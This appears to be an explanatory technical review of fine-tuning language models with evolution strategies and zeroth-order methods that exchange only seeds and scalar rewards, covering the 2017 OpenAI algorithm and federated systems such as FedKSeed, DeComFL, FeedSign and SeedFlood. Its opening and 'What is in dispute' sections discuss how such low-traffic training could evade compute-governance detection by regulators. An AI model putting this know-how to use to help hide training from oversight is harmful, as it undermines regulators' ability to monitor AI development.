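# Fine-tuning language models across scattered machines by exchanging only random seeds and rewards

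## Evolution strategies and the bandwidth problem in distributed training

An evolution strategy (ES) is a way of training a neural network without computing gradients. It tries many small random changes to the network, scores each changed copy on a task, and moves the network towards the changes that scored best. The idea is decades old, but since 2023 several research groups have used it, or closely related methods, to adapt large language models. Part of its appeal is that the machines need to exchange almost no data. In ordinary training each machine sends a number for each of the model's billions of parameters, whereas under an ES it sends one score per trial. Machines on different continents, with household internet connections, could in principle adapt one large model together, which might leave less for a government monitoring AI training to detect.

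### Parameters, gradients and fine-tuning

A language model consists of layers of simple processing units, and every connection between units has a numerical strength, called a parameter or weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes. A developer needs a score to know which way to adjust them. When the right answer is known, as with the next word of an existing text, the score is usually a loss, which falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the right answer. When a checker can only judge the finished result, as with computer code, the score is a reward, which rises as the results improve.

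The gradient of that score lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the score would change if that parameter rose slightly and all the others stayed fixed. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the whole list at once. The computer runs an input forward through the layers, keeps the intermediate values, and then works backwards from the loss, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an online book on training with large groups of chips, divides a training step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimisation step that uses the gradient to change the parameters.

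Because of all this bookkeeping, training a model by backpropagation took up to 12 times as much memory as running it in tests by Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*. One chip with 80 GB of memory could run a model with 30 billion parameters, but could train one with only 2.7 billion this way.

Developers train a language model in stages. Pre-training on an enormous body of text uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Fine-tuning then trains the resulting model further, with a smaller dataset or a reward, to make it better at a particular kind of work. It may change all the same parameters, but it starts from an already capable model and needs far less computation.

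### Why machines that train together exchange gradients

The simplest way to speed up training is data parallelism, which means copying the model onto several machines and giving each one a different share of the data. Because the machines process different examples, they compute different gradients, and the copies would drift apart if each machine applied its own. So at every step the machines average their gradients and all apply the average. This keeps the copies identical and gives the same update as one machine working through all the data, but it requires each machine to send its gradient, which has one entry for every parameter.

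For a model with 8 billion parameters, at the common precision of 2 bytes per entry, that message is 16 GB, or 128 gigabits. Sending it over a 100 Mbit/s line takes 1,280 seconds, about 21 minutes. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, takes 100 Mbit/s as the speed of a consumer connection and 400 Gbit/s or more as the speed of links inside modern data centres. At 400 Gbit/s, sending the same message takes about a third of a second.

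That is one message, in one direction, for one step. Malladi's group fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model by backpropagation in 625 steps. If they had sent full gradients over a 100 Mbit/s line, transmission alone would have taken about 35 minutes per step and about 15 days for the whole run. The chips would have been idle for most of that time. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which a batch takes 4 seconds to process and 60 seconds to synchronise over the internet, so the hardware does useful work 6.25% of the time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the most extreme figure, for pre-training a 671-billion-parameter model over home connections with an upload speed of 60 Mbit/s. At 4 bytes per entry, each update would take about 8 days to exchange, and some 235,000 updates would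 take 5,000 years.

The 21 minutes apply when the machines train every parameter and synchronise at every step. Nobody proposes to train that way, so the figures are best read as a baseline. DiLoCo-type training, in which sites work alone for many steps and then exchange compressed parameter changes, greatly reduces the traffic. So does fine-tuning a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. LoRA, a popular version of this, trains 19 million parameters for a model of 66 billion, by Malladi's count. That makes a message of 38 MB, which a 100 Mbit/s line carries in about three seconds.

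### How an evolution strategy estimates a gradient

An ES avoids the large message by never computing a gradient. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) describes the method as "guess and check" on the parameters. Write θ for the full list of parameters and F(θ) for the reward that a model with those parameters earns. The computer draws a perturbation ε, a list of random numbers from the standard normal distribution, one for each parameter. It multiplies the perturbation by a small noise scale σ, adds it to θ, runs the changed model and records the reward. After n trials, which together make up the population, it forms the estimate

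g = (1/n) × the sum over all trials of F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ / σ

and moves θ a small step in the direction g. In words, the estimate is the average of reward times perturbation, divided by the noise scale. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used this form to train game-playing and simulated walking programs on as many as 1,440 processor cores.

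The estimator can be worked out by hand for a model with one parameter, θ, and a reward of −(θ − 1)², which is highest at θ = 1. The model starts at θ = 0, the noise scale σ is 0.1, and two trials draw the perturbations ε = +1 and ε = −1. The perturbed parameters are 0.1 and −0.1, and their rewards are −0.81 and −1.21. Multiplying each reward by its perturbation and dividing by the noise scale gives −8.1 and +12.1, which average to 2, the true slope at θ = 0. The first trial alone would have moved the parameter the wrong way, because most of each reward is a constant that doesn't depend on the perturbation. The constant's effect cancels only when the perturbations sum to zero.

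For this reason practitioners rarely use raw rewards from unpaired trials. Salimans and colleagues tested every perturbation together with its mirror image. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, subtracted the population's mean reward from each reward and divided by the standard deviation. Work on losses usually builds the pairing into the formula. In the notation common there, z is the perturbation, ε is now its scale, f is the loss, and the two-point estimator is

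g = [f(θ + εz) − f(θ − εz)] / (2ε) × z

The computer runs the model twice, once on either side of θ, takes the difference in loss as a slope along the direction z, and multiplies z by that slope to get g. Since f is a loss, the update subtracts g. Training that relies only on such scores is called zeroth-order optimisation, and ES is one family of these methods. The boundary between the families is loose. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), for example, describe the two-point method that Malladi's group applied to language models as inspired by ES and using one perturbation direction per update (*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*).

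Neither formula differentiates the score, so it is fair to ask why the result should have anything to do with a gradient. The answer involves a slightly different function, the smoothed objective, which is the average score of a cloud of models scattered around θ:

F_σ(θ) = the expected value of F(θ + σε)

Shifting θ a little shifts the whole cloud of models. Each model's score stays the same, but some models become more probable and others less, so the slope of the average score comes only from the changes in probability. For a normal distribution, the probability of the model at θ + σε changes at a relative rate of ε/σ. Weighting each score by that factor and averaging gives the expected value of F(θ + σε) ε/σ, which the ES estimator estimates from a finite sample. The two-point version has the same expected value because a normal distribution is symmetric. Since −z is as likely as z, its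 two terms contribute equally on average, and the 2 in the denominator corrects for counting both.

The paired forms became popular because the single-trial form often has high variance. Gao and Sener (2022) show in *Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search* that these estimators are unbiased for the gradient of the smoothed objective but biased for the gradient of the original one. The two gradients nearly agree when the noise scale is small. Smoothing is an advantage when rewards are either right or wrong. Such a reward is flat almost everywhere and jumps where an answer flips, so its gradient is useless. The smoothed reward is the share of nearby models that answer correctly, which changes gradually with the parameters and so has a usable gradient.

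Each pair of runs gives the estimators little information, because it measures the slope along only one random direction in a space with billions of dimensions. In 2017 OpenAI reported that ES could be up to 1,000 times slower than backpropagation on the standard task of recognising handwritten digits. It thought ES was competitive only in reinforcement learning, where the ordinary method also has to estimate its gradient from sampled attempts. Few people expected ES to work on models thousands of times larger. Malladi and colleagues then fine-tuned models of up to 66 billion parameters with the two-point estimator, and Qiu's group tuned all the parameters of models of up to 8 billion with populations of 30. On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, the group's ES raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 8.1% to 61.2%, while the best of the reinforcement learning runs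 they compared it with reached 51.3%. Results on one puzzle are weak evidence that the method works generally, but they show that ES can search a space this large.

Each trial adds to the sum a perturbation multiplied by one number. Any machine can regenerate the perturbation from a short random seed, so the machines only need to exchange the seed and the number. This takes a few bytes instead of 16 GB, and would still take a few bytes if the model were ten times larger.

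### Distributed and decentralised training

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of scattered training. In distributed training, one central entity directs the work across several distant sites. An AI company might choose this because no single location can supply enough electricity, and they cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained in more than one data centre. Decentralised training uses computers contributed by a community of participants, with no central coordinator. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion parameters that the start-up Prime Intellect trained on chips on different continents, although they note that no project had yet become fully decentralised.

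Other sources use "decentralized" less consistently. Epoch AI applies it both to giant companies linking their own data centres and to volunteers pooling spare machines. *SeedFlood* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026) uses it for a network in which each machine communicates only with its neighbours, whoever owns the machines.

Whether one developer owns all the machines or strangers contribute them matters for an ES because the method uses each reported score without checking it. A developer who owns every site can install identical software everywhere and has little reason to doubt the scores. Among strangers, a participant may drop out, run different hardware or send a false score. A regulator can inspect the company in the first case, but in the second there may be no one with the power to stop the run.

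### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about whether removing the bandwidth barrier makes scattered fine-tuning practical. Kim and colleagues say SeedFlood, a protocol that passes seeds and scalars from neighbour to neighbour, makes possible kinds of training previously considered impractical. They tested it on models of more than a billion parameters and on networks of up to 128 machines. Epoch AI, writing mainly about pre-training, argues that existing compression methods already allow much larger runs over the internet and that computing power is the scarce resource. The largest active network it found had about one three-hundredth of the throughput of a leading data centre. If computing power also limits fine-tuning, a method that saves bandwidth by running the model many more times could worsen the shortage. However, fine-tuning needs much less computation than pre-training, so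 Epoch AI's conclusion may not apply to it.

The other disagreement is about detection. Compute governance, the regulation of AI through the chips and computation it needs, has relied on large clusters being hard to hide, because they use so much power and land. Rahman considers a developer who splits the hardware into sites too small for any registration rule, each with no more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Inspectors could no longer find such sites by their heat and electricity use, and would have to fall back on network monitoring and in-person observation. Rahman's calculations assume first-order training, in which the sites still exchange compressed gradients. An ES would remove most of that traffic as well, which could make training harder to find. But several of the countermeasures Rahman proposes, including chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing, do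 not depend on traffic, and Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication training changes how developers can use chips without reducing the number they need. An ES would therefore help a developer hide only to the extent that regulators would otherwise have relied on network traffic.

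## How workers rebuild an update from seeds and rewards

The small messages come from an algorithm that Salimans and colleagues published in 2017 to spread reinforcement learning over more than a thousand processor cores. They trained policies, which are networks that take in the state of a game or a simulated body and choose the next action. The reward was the total score for one attempt, or episode. *Scaling Up RL Using Evolution Strategies*, a talk by Salimans, Ho and colleagues from the same year, explains the motive. Processor clock speeds had stopped rising while the number of cores kept growing, so communication between cores would eventually become the bottleneck.

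### The algorithm step by step

Before training starts, every worker receives the same starting parameters and learns which random seeds all the other workers will use. A random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same seed. Each update then takes four steps:

1. Each worker generates a perturbation from its own seed, multiplies it by the noise scale σ and adds it to its copy of the parameters.
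2. It runs the changed policy for an episode and records the reward.
3. It sends that reward, a single number, to every other worker and receives theirs.
4. It regenerates the perturbations of all n workers from their seeds and computes the new parameters:

θ_new = θ + α/(nσ) × the sum over all workers of Fⱼ εⱼ

Here Fⱼ is the reward worker j reported, εⱼ is worker j's perturbation, and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. All the workers put the same numbers into the same formula, so they compute the same new parameters without sending parameters to each other.

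In ordinary data parallelism, machines have to receive each other's gradients in full. Under an ES, each worker can already regenerate the directions the others tried from their seeds, so it needs only their rewards. But every worker then has to repeat the update calculation for the whole population, which takes more compute as the model grows.

The workers also have to wait for the slowest episode before they can update. Salimans and colleagues limited the wait by capping episode length. They calculated that a cap of twice the average length would keep the processors busy more than half the time, even in the worst case.

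### An example with two workers

Suppose the model has two parameters, currently (1.0, 2.0), and the noise scale is 0.1. Two workers each try one perturbation.

| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation from the worker's seed | (0.5, −1) | (−1, 0.2) |
| Parameters it tests | (1.05, 1.9) | (0.9, 2.02) |
| Reward it reports | 3 | 1 |
| Normalised reward | +1 | −1 |

Worker A receives the number 1 from worker B and regenerates B's perturbation, (−1, 0.2), from B's seed. The two rewards have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they normalise to +1 and −1. Worker A multiplies each perturbation by its normalised reward and adds the results:

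(+1) × (0.5, −1) + (−1) × (−1, 0.2) = (1.5, −1.2)

Dividing by the number of trials, two, gives (0.75, −0.6). With a learning rate of 0.1, the step is (0.075, −0.06) and the new parameters are (1.075, 1.94). This follows Qiu and colleagues' version of the rule for language models, which absorbs the division by σ into the learning rate. Worker B does the same calculation with the same numbers and also gets (1.075, 1.94).

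B's poor result contributes as much as A's good one, because the update moves away from B's perturbation as well as towards A's.

### Shared noise, mirrored trials and ranks

Each worker needs time to generate the random numbers for every worker's perturbation. Salimans and colleagues saved most of that time with a shared noise table. At the start of training, each worker fills a large block of memory with the same normally distributed random numbers, and each perturbation is a randomly chosen part of that block. A worker can then rebuild another worker's perturbation by looking it up. Rebuilding the perturbations and updating the parameters took a small fraction of the total time, even with 1,440 workers. Perturbations from different updates are not strictly independent, because they can share some of the same numbers, but this caused no trouble in practice. *Simple random search provides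 a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) uses the same method, with workers sending each other positions in the table.

A noise table that covers every parameter without repeating itself needs at least as many entries as the model has parameters. That is easy with a million parameters, which Salimans and colleagues gave as a typical size for a policy, but awkward with 8 billion. Implementations for language models regenerate the noise from seeds instead. Qiu and colleagues do this one layer at a time, so a worker never stores more than one layer's noise. Malladi and colleagues' method resets the generator to the same seed four times per update: to move the parameters in one direction, move them in the opposite direction, restore them, and apply the update.

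Salimans and colleagues used mirrored trials to reduce variance, which suits this scheme because one seed serves for both the perturbation and its mirror image. They also replaced the raw rewards with ranks. If four trials earned raw rewards of 10, 12, 15 and 900, the last would determine almost the whole update. Ranking might turn these rewards into evenly spaced weights such as −0.5, −0.17, 0.17 and 0.5, so that the last trial still gets the highest weight but no longer dominates the update. Ranking also made ES less likely to get stuck early in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though better ones exist elsewhere.

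Mania and colleagues objected that ranking changes the direction of the update, which makes it hard to say what the algorithm is maximising. They divided by the standard deviation of the rewards instead. The choice hardly affects communication, since workers can broadcast raw rewards and each apply the same transformation on arrival. Under either scheme, every worker needs every reward, because a worker that misses one will calculate different ranks or a different standard deviation, and therefore a different update from the others.

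### What the 2017 experiments found

The best-known experiment trained a simulated three-dimensional humanoid to walk. Salimans and colleagues needed about 11 hours on one machine with 18 cores, roughly as long as the reinforcement learning methods of the time took. With 1,440 workers on 80 machines, they needed under 10 minutes. Using 80 times as many cores made training at least 66 times faster, so very little was lost to coordination. Salimans and colleagues said in their talk that the machines cost $12 an hour to rent from Amazon, and an hour was long enough to run the experiment six times.

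ES scored higher than A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method that uses backpropagation, on 23 of 51 Atari video games and lower on the other 28. According to OpenAI's announcement, ES trained for one hour per game on 720 cores, while A3C trained for a day on 32 cores. The two methods therefore used about the same processor time, 720 and 768 core-hours, but ES finished sooner because its work was spread over more cores.

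ES needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match A3C on most Atari games. This was practical because a trial without backpropagation takes about a third of the computation. On simulated movement tasks, ES matched TRPO, another reinforcement learning method, with less than a third of the data for swimming but needed almost eight times as much for two-legged walking.

These results are good evidence that the trials can run in parallel with almost no waste, but weaker evidence that the humanoid task needed a cluster. Mania and colleagues reached the same walking score with a simpler random search and a linear policy, with no neural network. Half of their 100 runs took at most 21 minutes on one 48-core machine. They estimated that their method was at least 15 times more computationally efficient than ES. The networks of 2017 were also tiny by current standards. At 4 bytes per entry, the gradient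 of a million-parameter policy is a 4 MB message, which machines in one data centre can exchange easily. The bandwidth advantage became much larger when researchers applied ES to language models.

### Counting the bytes for a language model

In the Countdown experiments of Qiu and colleagues, each update used 30 perturbations and each run lasted 500 updates. If each perturbation requires a 4-byte seed and a 4-byte reward, one update takes 30 × 8 = 240 bytes, whatever the size of the model, and the whole run takes 120 KB. A 100 Mbit/s line carries that in about a hundredth of a second. If the workers agree on the seeds in advance, as in the 2017 algorithm, they send only the rewards, which halves the total. By comparison, 500 full gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model would come to 8 TB for each worker.

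Real traffic would be heavier, because an internet packet usually carries at least 40 bytes of addressing and control information in addition to the 8 bytes of content. If 30 workers each try one perturbation and send the result separately to the 29 others, one update produces roughly 40 KB of traffic across the whole network, which is still negligible.

Some newer methods also need more than one scalar per trial. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives extra weight to problems that the model seldom solves, and to calculate the weights, the system has to know which problems each perturbed model got right. The paper's mathematics runs used 30 perturbations and 1,024 problems per update, so sending one bit per answer would add 3,840 bytes to each update.

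The larger transfers come before training begins. Each worker needs a copy of the starting model, which takes up 16 GB at 8 billion parameters, the same as one full gradient. It also needs the training problems, but these can fit in a small file. Qiu's group trained on only 200 Countdown examples.

### The log as a complete record

If someone saves the seeds and rewards in order, the result is a log of the whole fine-tuning run. Each perturbation depends only on its seed, so under the simple update rule the final model is

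θ_final = θ_start + (α/n) × the sum over all updates and trials of (normalised reward × perturbation)

Anyone who has the log, the starting weights, the random number generator and the update rule with its settings can therefore rebuild the fine-tuned model exactly, as long as their hardware gives the same arithmetic results.

Malladi and colleagues proposed using such a log to store fine-tuned models compactly. Their method tries one perturbation direction per update, and a single seed generates the seeds for all the updates. The log consists of that seed and one 2-byte number per update, the slope of the loss along the perturbation. For a model with 66 billion parameters and 20,000 updates, this comes to about 40 KB, while the fine-tuned weights would fill 132 GB at 2 bytes each. LoRA needs 38 MB, almost a thousand times more than the log, and prefix tuning, which trains a short set of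 extra inputs to the model, needs 12 MB. Rebuilding the model from the log requires no training data and no runs of the model, because the data affects the updates only through the recorded slopes.

A file this small can describe a change to 66 billion parameters because the change is restricted to 20,000 random directions. The seeds determine these directions, and the log records only how far to move along each one. Backpropagation can move the parameters in directions that depend on the data, which can't be regenerated from a short seed.

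The log also makes it easy for a worker to join late. A worker that arrives after 400 of the 500 Countdown updates can download the original model from any public source, fetch 96 KB of seeds and rewards, and apply the 12,000 perturbations itself. No other worker has to upload 16 GB to it. A worker that loses its connection for an hour can catch up the same way from where it stopped.

Catching up takes more work with an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts each step using running averages of earlier gradients, because a newcomer must reconstruct those averages as well as the parameters. Mania and colleagues point out that OpenAI's version of ES used Adam. The log alone is still enough to reconstruct both, and Malladi and colleagues describe a version of Adam that recomputes its averages from saved losses and regenerated perturbations.

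If the log leaks, an outsider who knows the starting model, the generator and the update rule can also rebuild the fine-tuned weights from it, and the file is small enough to attach to an email. Encryption would protect the log in transit. Agreeing on the seeds privately in advance would also help, since an eavesdropper would then see only a list of rewards. A developer could also give the log to an auditor, who could check that it leads from the stated starting model to the released one. However, the log contains none of the training problems, so the auditor would have to test the rebuilt model to find out what it had learned.

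### What existing software sends

Much of the software sends the parameters anyway, which loses most of this saving. In the code that OpenAI released, a master process broadcasts the full parameters to the workers at every iteration, and the workers send back their rewards. OpenAI used a similar implementation for the humanoid result, its best-known demonstration of scaling, so the workers in that run also received the full parameters and sent back tiny messages.

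Sending workers fresh parameters every time added little overhead with small policies and machines in one cloud, and it made the system more robust. Workers did not need to store anything about the run. OpenAI could use cheap rented machines that Amazon might reclaim at any moment, because losing one did not disrupt the others.

Software for language models follows the same pattern. In the implementation by Qiu and colleagues, each process evaluates perturbations from its assigned seeds, but only the main process computes the update, and the others then copy its parameters. Sun and colleagues describe the same arrangement and have applied their method to a model with 14 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, the main process sends each worker 28 GB after every update. This takes just over half a second on a 400 Gbit/s data-centre link, but about 37 minutes on a 100 Mbit/s line. Even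 with an 8-billion-parameter model, sending the parameters 500 times over the slower line would take more than seven days.

On a single cluster, having one worker rebuild the perturbations and copy its parameters to the others saves them the work and removes any small numerical differences between them. Developers would lose both advantages if they trained over ordinary internet connections. The software change looks modest, because the main worker already rebuilds every perturbation from its seed. The other workers would need to receive all the rewards and run the same calculation. In exact arithmetic this produces the same model, so the accuracy that these groups report should carry over to a scattered run. Their running times may not, because they measured them on systems where one worker did the rebuilding and sent out the result.

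## The case that scattered fine-tuning is now practical

Researchers in federated learning have built systems in which every machine rebuilds the update itself. Federated learning trains one model across many clients, such as phones or hospitals, that send updates but keep their data. In the standard method, FedAvg, each client downloads the model from a central server, trains it on its own data and sends the changed model back. The server averages the models it receives. For a 3-billion-parameter model, each client transfers about 13 GB per round.

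Qin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Full-Parameter Tuning of Billion-Sized Language Models*, point out that people's devices constantly generate private text that could improve a model. LoRA makes the messages between machines smaller, but they argue that it often performs worse than tuning all the parameters, especially when clients hold very different data. If machines exchanged only seeds and scalars and didn't need backpropagation, any machine that can run the model could in principle help tune all of it over an ordinary connection.

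### A fixed pool of seeds

Qin's group set out to fix a problem with an earlier scheme by Zelikman, Huang and colleagues, in which clients exchanged seeds and scalars and each client applied everyone's updates. The scheme saved bandwidth, but the computation it required grew with every round. If 50 clients take 200 steps each in every round, a client has 300,000 perturbations to regenerate after 30 rounds. For a 3-billion-parameter model, Qin and colleagues estimated that this would take more than five hours on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip, and more than 60 hours on an Apple M2, a laptop chip.

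Their system, FedKSeed, reuses a fixed pool of seeds. The server draws 4,096 seeds at the start and keeps a running total for each one. When a client reports a slope for a seed, the server adds it to that seed's total. Suppose three clients report slopes of 2, −1 and 4 for the same seed. Ignoring the weights that the server gives to different clients, the total is 5, and anyone rebuilding the model regenerates that perturbation once and multiplies it by 5. The current model is always

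θ = θ_start − α × the sum over the pool of (total slope for the seed × its perturbation)

so catching up never takes more than 4,096 perturbations, however long the run has lasted.

In each round, an active client downloads the totals and rebuilds the model. It then takes 200 training steps on its own data. For each step, it picks a seed from the pool and one training example, measures the slope with the two-point estimator, and updates its local copy. Finally, it sends its list of seeds and slopes to the server, which needs no copy of the model.

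Each active client exchanges 17,988 bytes per round, the sum of 4,096 totals of 4 bytes each, one 4-byte seed that generates the whole pool, and 200 pairs of 8 bytes each. The "under 18 kilobytes" in the paper's full title therefore refers to a single round. The runs lasted 40 or 60 rounds, but only 5% of the clients took part in each round, so an average client joined two or three times and exchanged 36 to 54 KB in all.

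Qin and colleagues tested FedKSeed on Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks. They gave each of 738 training tasks to a different client, then scored the model's answers on 119 other tasks with Rouge-L, which measures how closely the sequence of words matches a reference answer. With the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA-3B, FedKSeed scored 29.8, FedAvg 27.9, and the best of the methods that train only a few added parameters 28.1. On Dolly-15K, a set of instructions and answers, FedKSeed scored 35.6 and FedAvg 34.3 with the more uneven of two ways of dividing the data.

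The results support the conclusion that FedKSeed did no measurably worse than these baselines. It would be surprising if estimated gradients were better than exact ones, and the margins are only one or two points, from four runs each. FedAvg might also have done better with another schedule, because its clients trained on all their data before each averaging step, which can make their models diverge when the data differ.

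Fine-tuning also seems to need few adjustable numbers. With a fixed pool of seeds, FedKSeed in effect adjusts only a few thousand to tune a model with billions of parameters. Accuracy fell when the pool had fewer than about 1,024 seeds and stopped improving above about 4,096. FedKSeed-Pro, a refined version that picks the seeds with the steepest slopes more often, scored 30.2 on Natural Instructions with half as many seeds.

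Later work has changed the design. Legate, Rish and Belilovsky (2025), in *Warming Up for Zeroth-Order Federated Pre-Training with Low Resource Clients*, report better results when clients take one step per round instead of hundreds. The messages are small enough to make such frequent communication practical. They also extended the approach to models that start from random parameters, but only after well-equipped clients had trained the model by backpropagation. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FedKRSO*, kept the pool of seeds but went back to backpropagation. For each seed, their clients send a matrix of totals instead of the single number used in FedKSeed. This makes the gradients more accurate, but the messages again grow with the model.

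### Scalars in both directions

In some earlier systems, clients sent scalars to the server, but the server still sent back the full model. *Achieving Dimension-Free Communication in Federated Learning via Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduced DeComFL, which sends only seeds and scalars in both directions.

In the 2017 algorithm, each worker tries its own perturbation, but in DeComFL all the clients in a round try the same perturbations, each on its own data. The server can therefore average the clients' slopes for each perturbation into a single number. It also records which round each client last joined, so it can send a returning client only the seeds and average slopes it missed.

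Clients may take several local steps before reporting, but they then have to undo them. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and two clients measure slopes of 4 and 2 along the same perturbation. The first moves its copy of the model by −0.4 along that direction and the second by −0.2. The average slope is 3, so the agreed step is −0.3. If both clients kept their own steps, their copies would differ, and applying the same later scalars would not produce the same model on each. They therefore return to the starting point and apply the agreed step.

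Li and colleagues fine-tuned two of Meta's OPT models, with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They used eight clients, two of which took part in each round, and ten perturbations per update. The table gives the larger model's results, including the traffic between the server and one client over the whole run.

| Task | FedAvg accuracy | FedAvg traffic | DeComFL accuracy | DeComFL traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
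| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 1.27 TB | 90.8% | 0.24 MB |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 63.8% | 5.08 TB | 62.5% | 1.80 MB |
| What a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 65.7% | 1.27 TB | 64.2% | 0.36 MB |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 66.1% | 2.54 TB | 60.9% | 1.80 MB |
| Whether a short passage implies a claim (CB) | 83.9% | 1.27 TB | 75.7% | 0.36 MB |
| Whether a word has the same meaning twice (WiC) | 65.8% | 1.27 TB | 56.1% | 0.24 MB |

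DeComFL matched FedAvg on sentiment and came within two points on two other tasks, but it trailed by five to ten points on the remaining three. It may have learned almost nothing on WiC, since Kim and colleagues later measured 56.9% for the same model without any fine-tuning, though on their own sample of test questions. DeComFL's traffic was millions of times smaller than FedAvg's in every case, and on most tasks it was about the same for the 1.3-billion-parameter model as for the 125-million-parameter one.

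That last observation matters because small messages can still add up to heavy traffic if training takes many rounds. In the worst case, the number of rounds that a zeroth-order method needs grows with the number of parameters. Li and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen if the loss curves sharply in only a few directions. They couldn't measure directly whether real models meet this condition, but their runs on a model with more than a billion parameters converged within thousands of rounds.

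### Using curvature without sending it

In *Converge Faster, Talk Less*, the same group (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2025) then tried to reduce the number of rounds. Their starting point is that the loss may change steeply with one parameter and hardly at all with another, so perturbing every parameter by the same amount is too much for the first and too little for the second. Information about this curvature would help, but sending it takes at least one number per parameter, and these systems are designed to avoid messages that large.

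In HiSo, each client works out the curvature itself. It keeps a running average of the squared past updates to each parameter, much as the Adam optimiser does, and divides the perturbation by the square root of that average. A parameter with an average of 4 gets half the usual perturbation, and one with an average of 0.01 gets ten times as much. Every client can rebuild the past updates from seeds and scalars, so they all calculate the same averages without sending anything extra. The method needs memory for one more number per parameter. A returning client must also replay the missed updates in order, because each perturbation depends on the averages at that moment, so it can't use FedKSeed's shortcut of adding up the slopes for each seed.

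With six clients and five perturbations per update, HiSo reached DeComFL's best score in fewer rounds on every task. The largest gain was on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, where a 350-million-parameter model needed 250 rounds instead of 1,350. The smallest was on film-review sentiment, where the 1.3-billion-parameter model needed 1,075 rounds instead of 1,500. With the largest model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, DeComFL took 1.5 to 2.3 times as many rounds as HiSo.

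HiSo closed less of the accuracy gap. With HiSo, the 1.3-billion-parameter model reached 90.3% on sentiment classification with 49 KB of traffic per client, while FedAdam, a first-order method, reached 92.9% with 0.79 TB. On SQuAD, HiSo scored 57.6 with 8 KB, and FedAdam scored 61.6 with 0.27 TB.

Meng, Tang and Wong (2026), in *ZorBA*, also tried to reduce memory use. A client has to store intermediate values for the parts of the model it perturbs, so their server assigns each client only as many layers as its memory can handle. They report that this converges faster than DeComFL and uses up to 62% less memory than the systems they compared it with, on the same two OPT models used to test DeComFL.

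### One bit per step

*FeedSign* (Cai, Chen and Zhu, 2025) reduced each client's message to the minimum, one bit. The server announces a seed, and every client measures the slope of its own loss along that seed's perturbation and reports only whether it is positive or negative. The server takes a majority vote and sends back the one-bit result, and every client moves its model a fixed distance in the winning direction.

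Discarding the size of the slope can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose five clients measure slopes of 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and −2.0. Their average is −0.26, so a system that averages would follow the fifth client. FeedSign would go the other way, by four votes to one. Voting loses useful information if the fifth client's data would improve the model most, but it also limits the harm a client can do with a false report.

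FeedSign's largest test fine-tuned OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 11 language tasks. Its average score was 66.1, compared with 53.3 before fine-tuning and 72.5 for first-order training on a single machine, so it achieved about two-thirds of first-order training's gain. It scored 87.3% on sentiment and 66.6% on yes-or-no questions, compared with 92.0% and 77.1% for first-order training. It beat first-order training on only two tasks, and on both, first-order training had made the model worse.

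Sending a single bit doesn't explain the shortfall, since a version that sent full seeds and slopes, 64 bits per step, did slightly worse, at 64.9. Malladi and colleagues' method on one machine came within about three points of first-order training, but took many more steps. Cai and colleagues gave every method the same total number of perturbations, so a group of clients, which uses several per step, trained for fewer steps. Longer runs might therefore close some of the gap.

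At one bit per step, ten thousand steps require sending 1,250 bytes in each direction, whereas sending a full update of OPT-13B takes 24 GB per step. The improvement on earlier scalar systems is small, because each packet also carries at least 40 bytes of overhead. Cutting the contents from 8 bytes to one bit therefore shrinks a packet only from 48 bytes to 41. Once messages are this small, shrinking them further hardly affects training time.

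### Training without a server

All these systems need a central server to collect the scalars and keep the log. In SeedFlood, a protocol by Kim and colleagues, clients communicate with their neighbours without a server, and they still all have the same model after each update.

The usual way to train without a server is gossip averaging, in which each client repeatedly replaces its model with the average of its own and its neighbours' models. This works poorly with seeds. If four clients, A, B, C and D, form a ring and A makes an update along a perturbation z, then after one round of averaging A, B and D each have a third of the update and C has none. After two rounds, A has a third and the others have two-ninths each. The shares keep changing as they approach a quarter.

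No single seed and scalar can describe such a model, because it is a mixture of many perturbations in changing proportions. Searching for a seed that happens to generate the same mixture would be hopeless. The clients could instead exchange lists of all past seeds and each seed's current share of the mixture. But every round of averaging changes the shares, and for each change a client would have to regenerate the perturbation and correct the model. With 16 clients, each would have 16,000 old perturbations to correct after 1,000 updates, and the list would keep growing.

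SeedFlood forwards the original messages instead of averaging models. In the ring of four, A sends its seed and scalar to B and D. Both apply a quarter of the update and forward the message to C, which also applies a quarter and ignores the second copy. After two hops, all four clients have made the same change. In any connected network, a message reaches every client in as many hops as separate the two most distant clients, which is 8 in a ring of 16. Flooding would be impractical with ordinary gradients because every link would have to carry every client's gradient at every update, about 42 GB for 16 clients and a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

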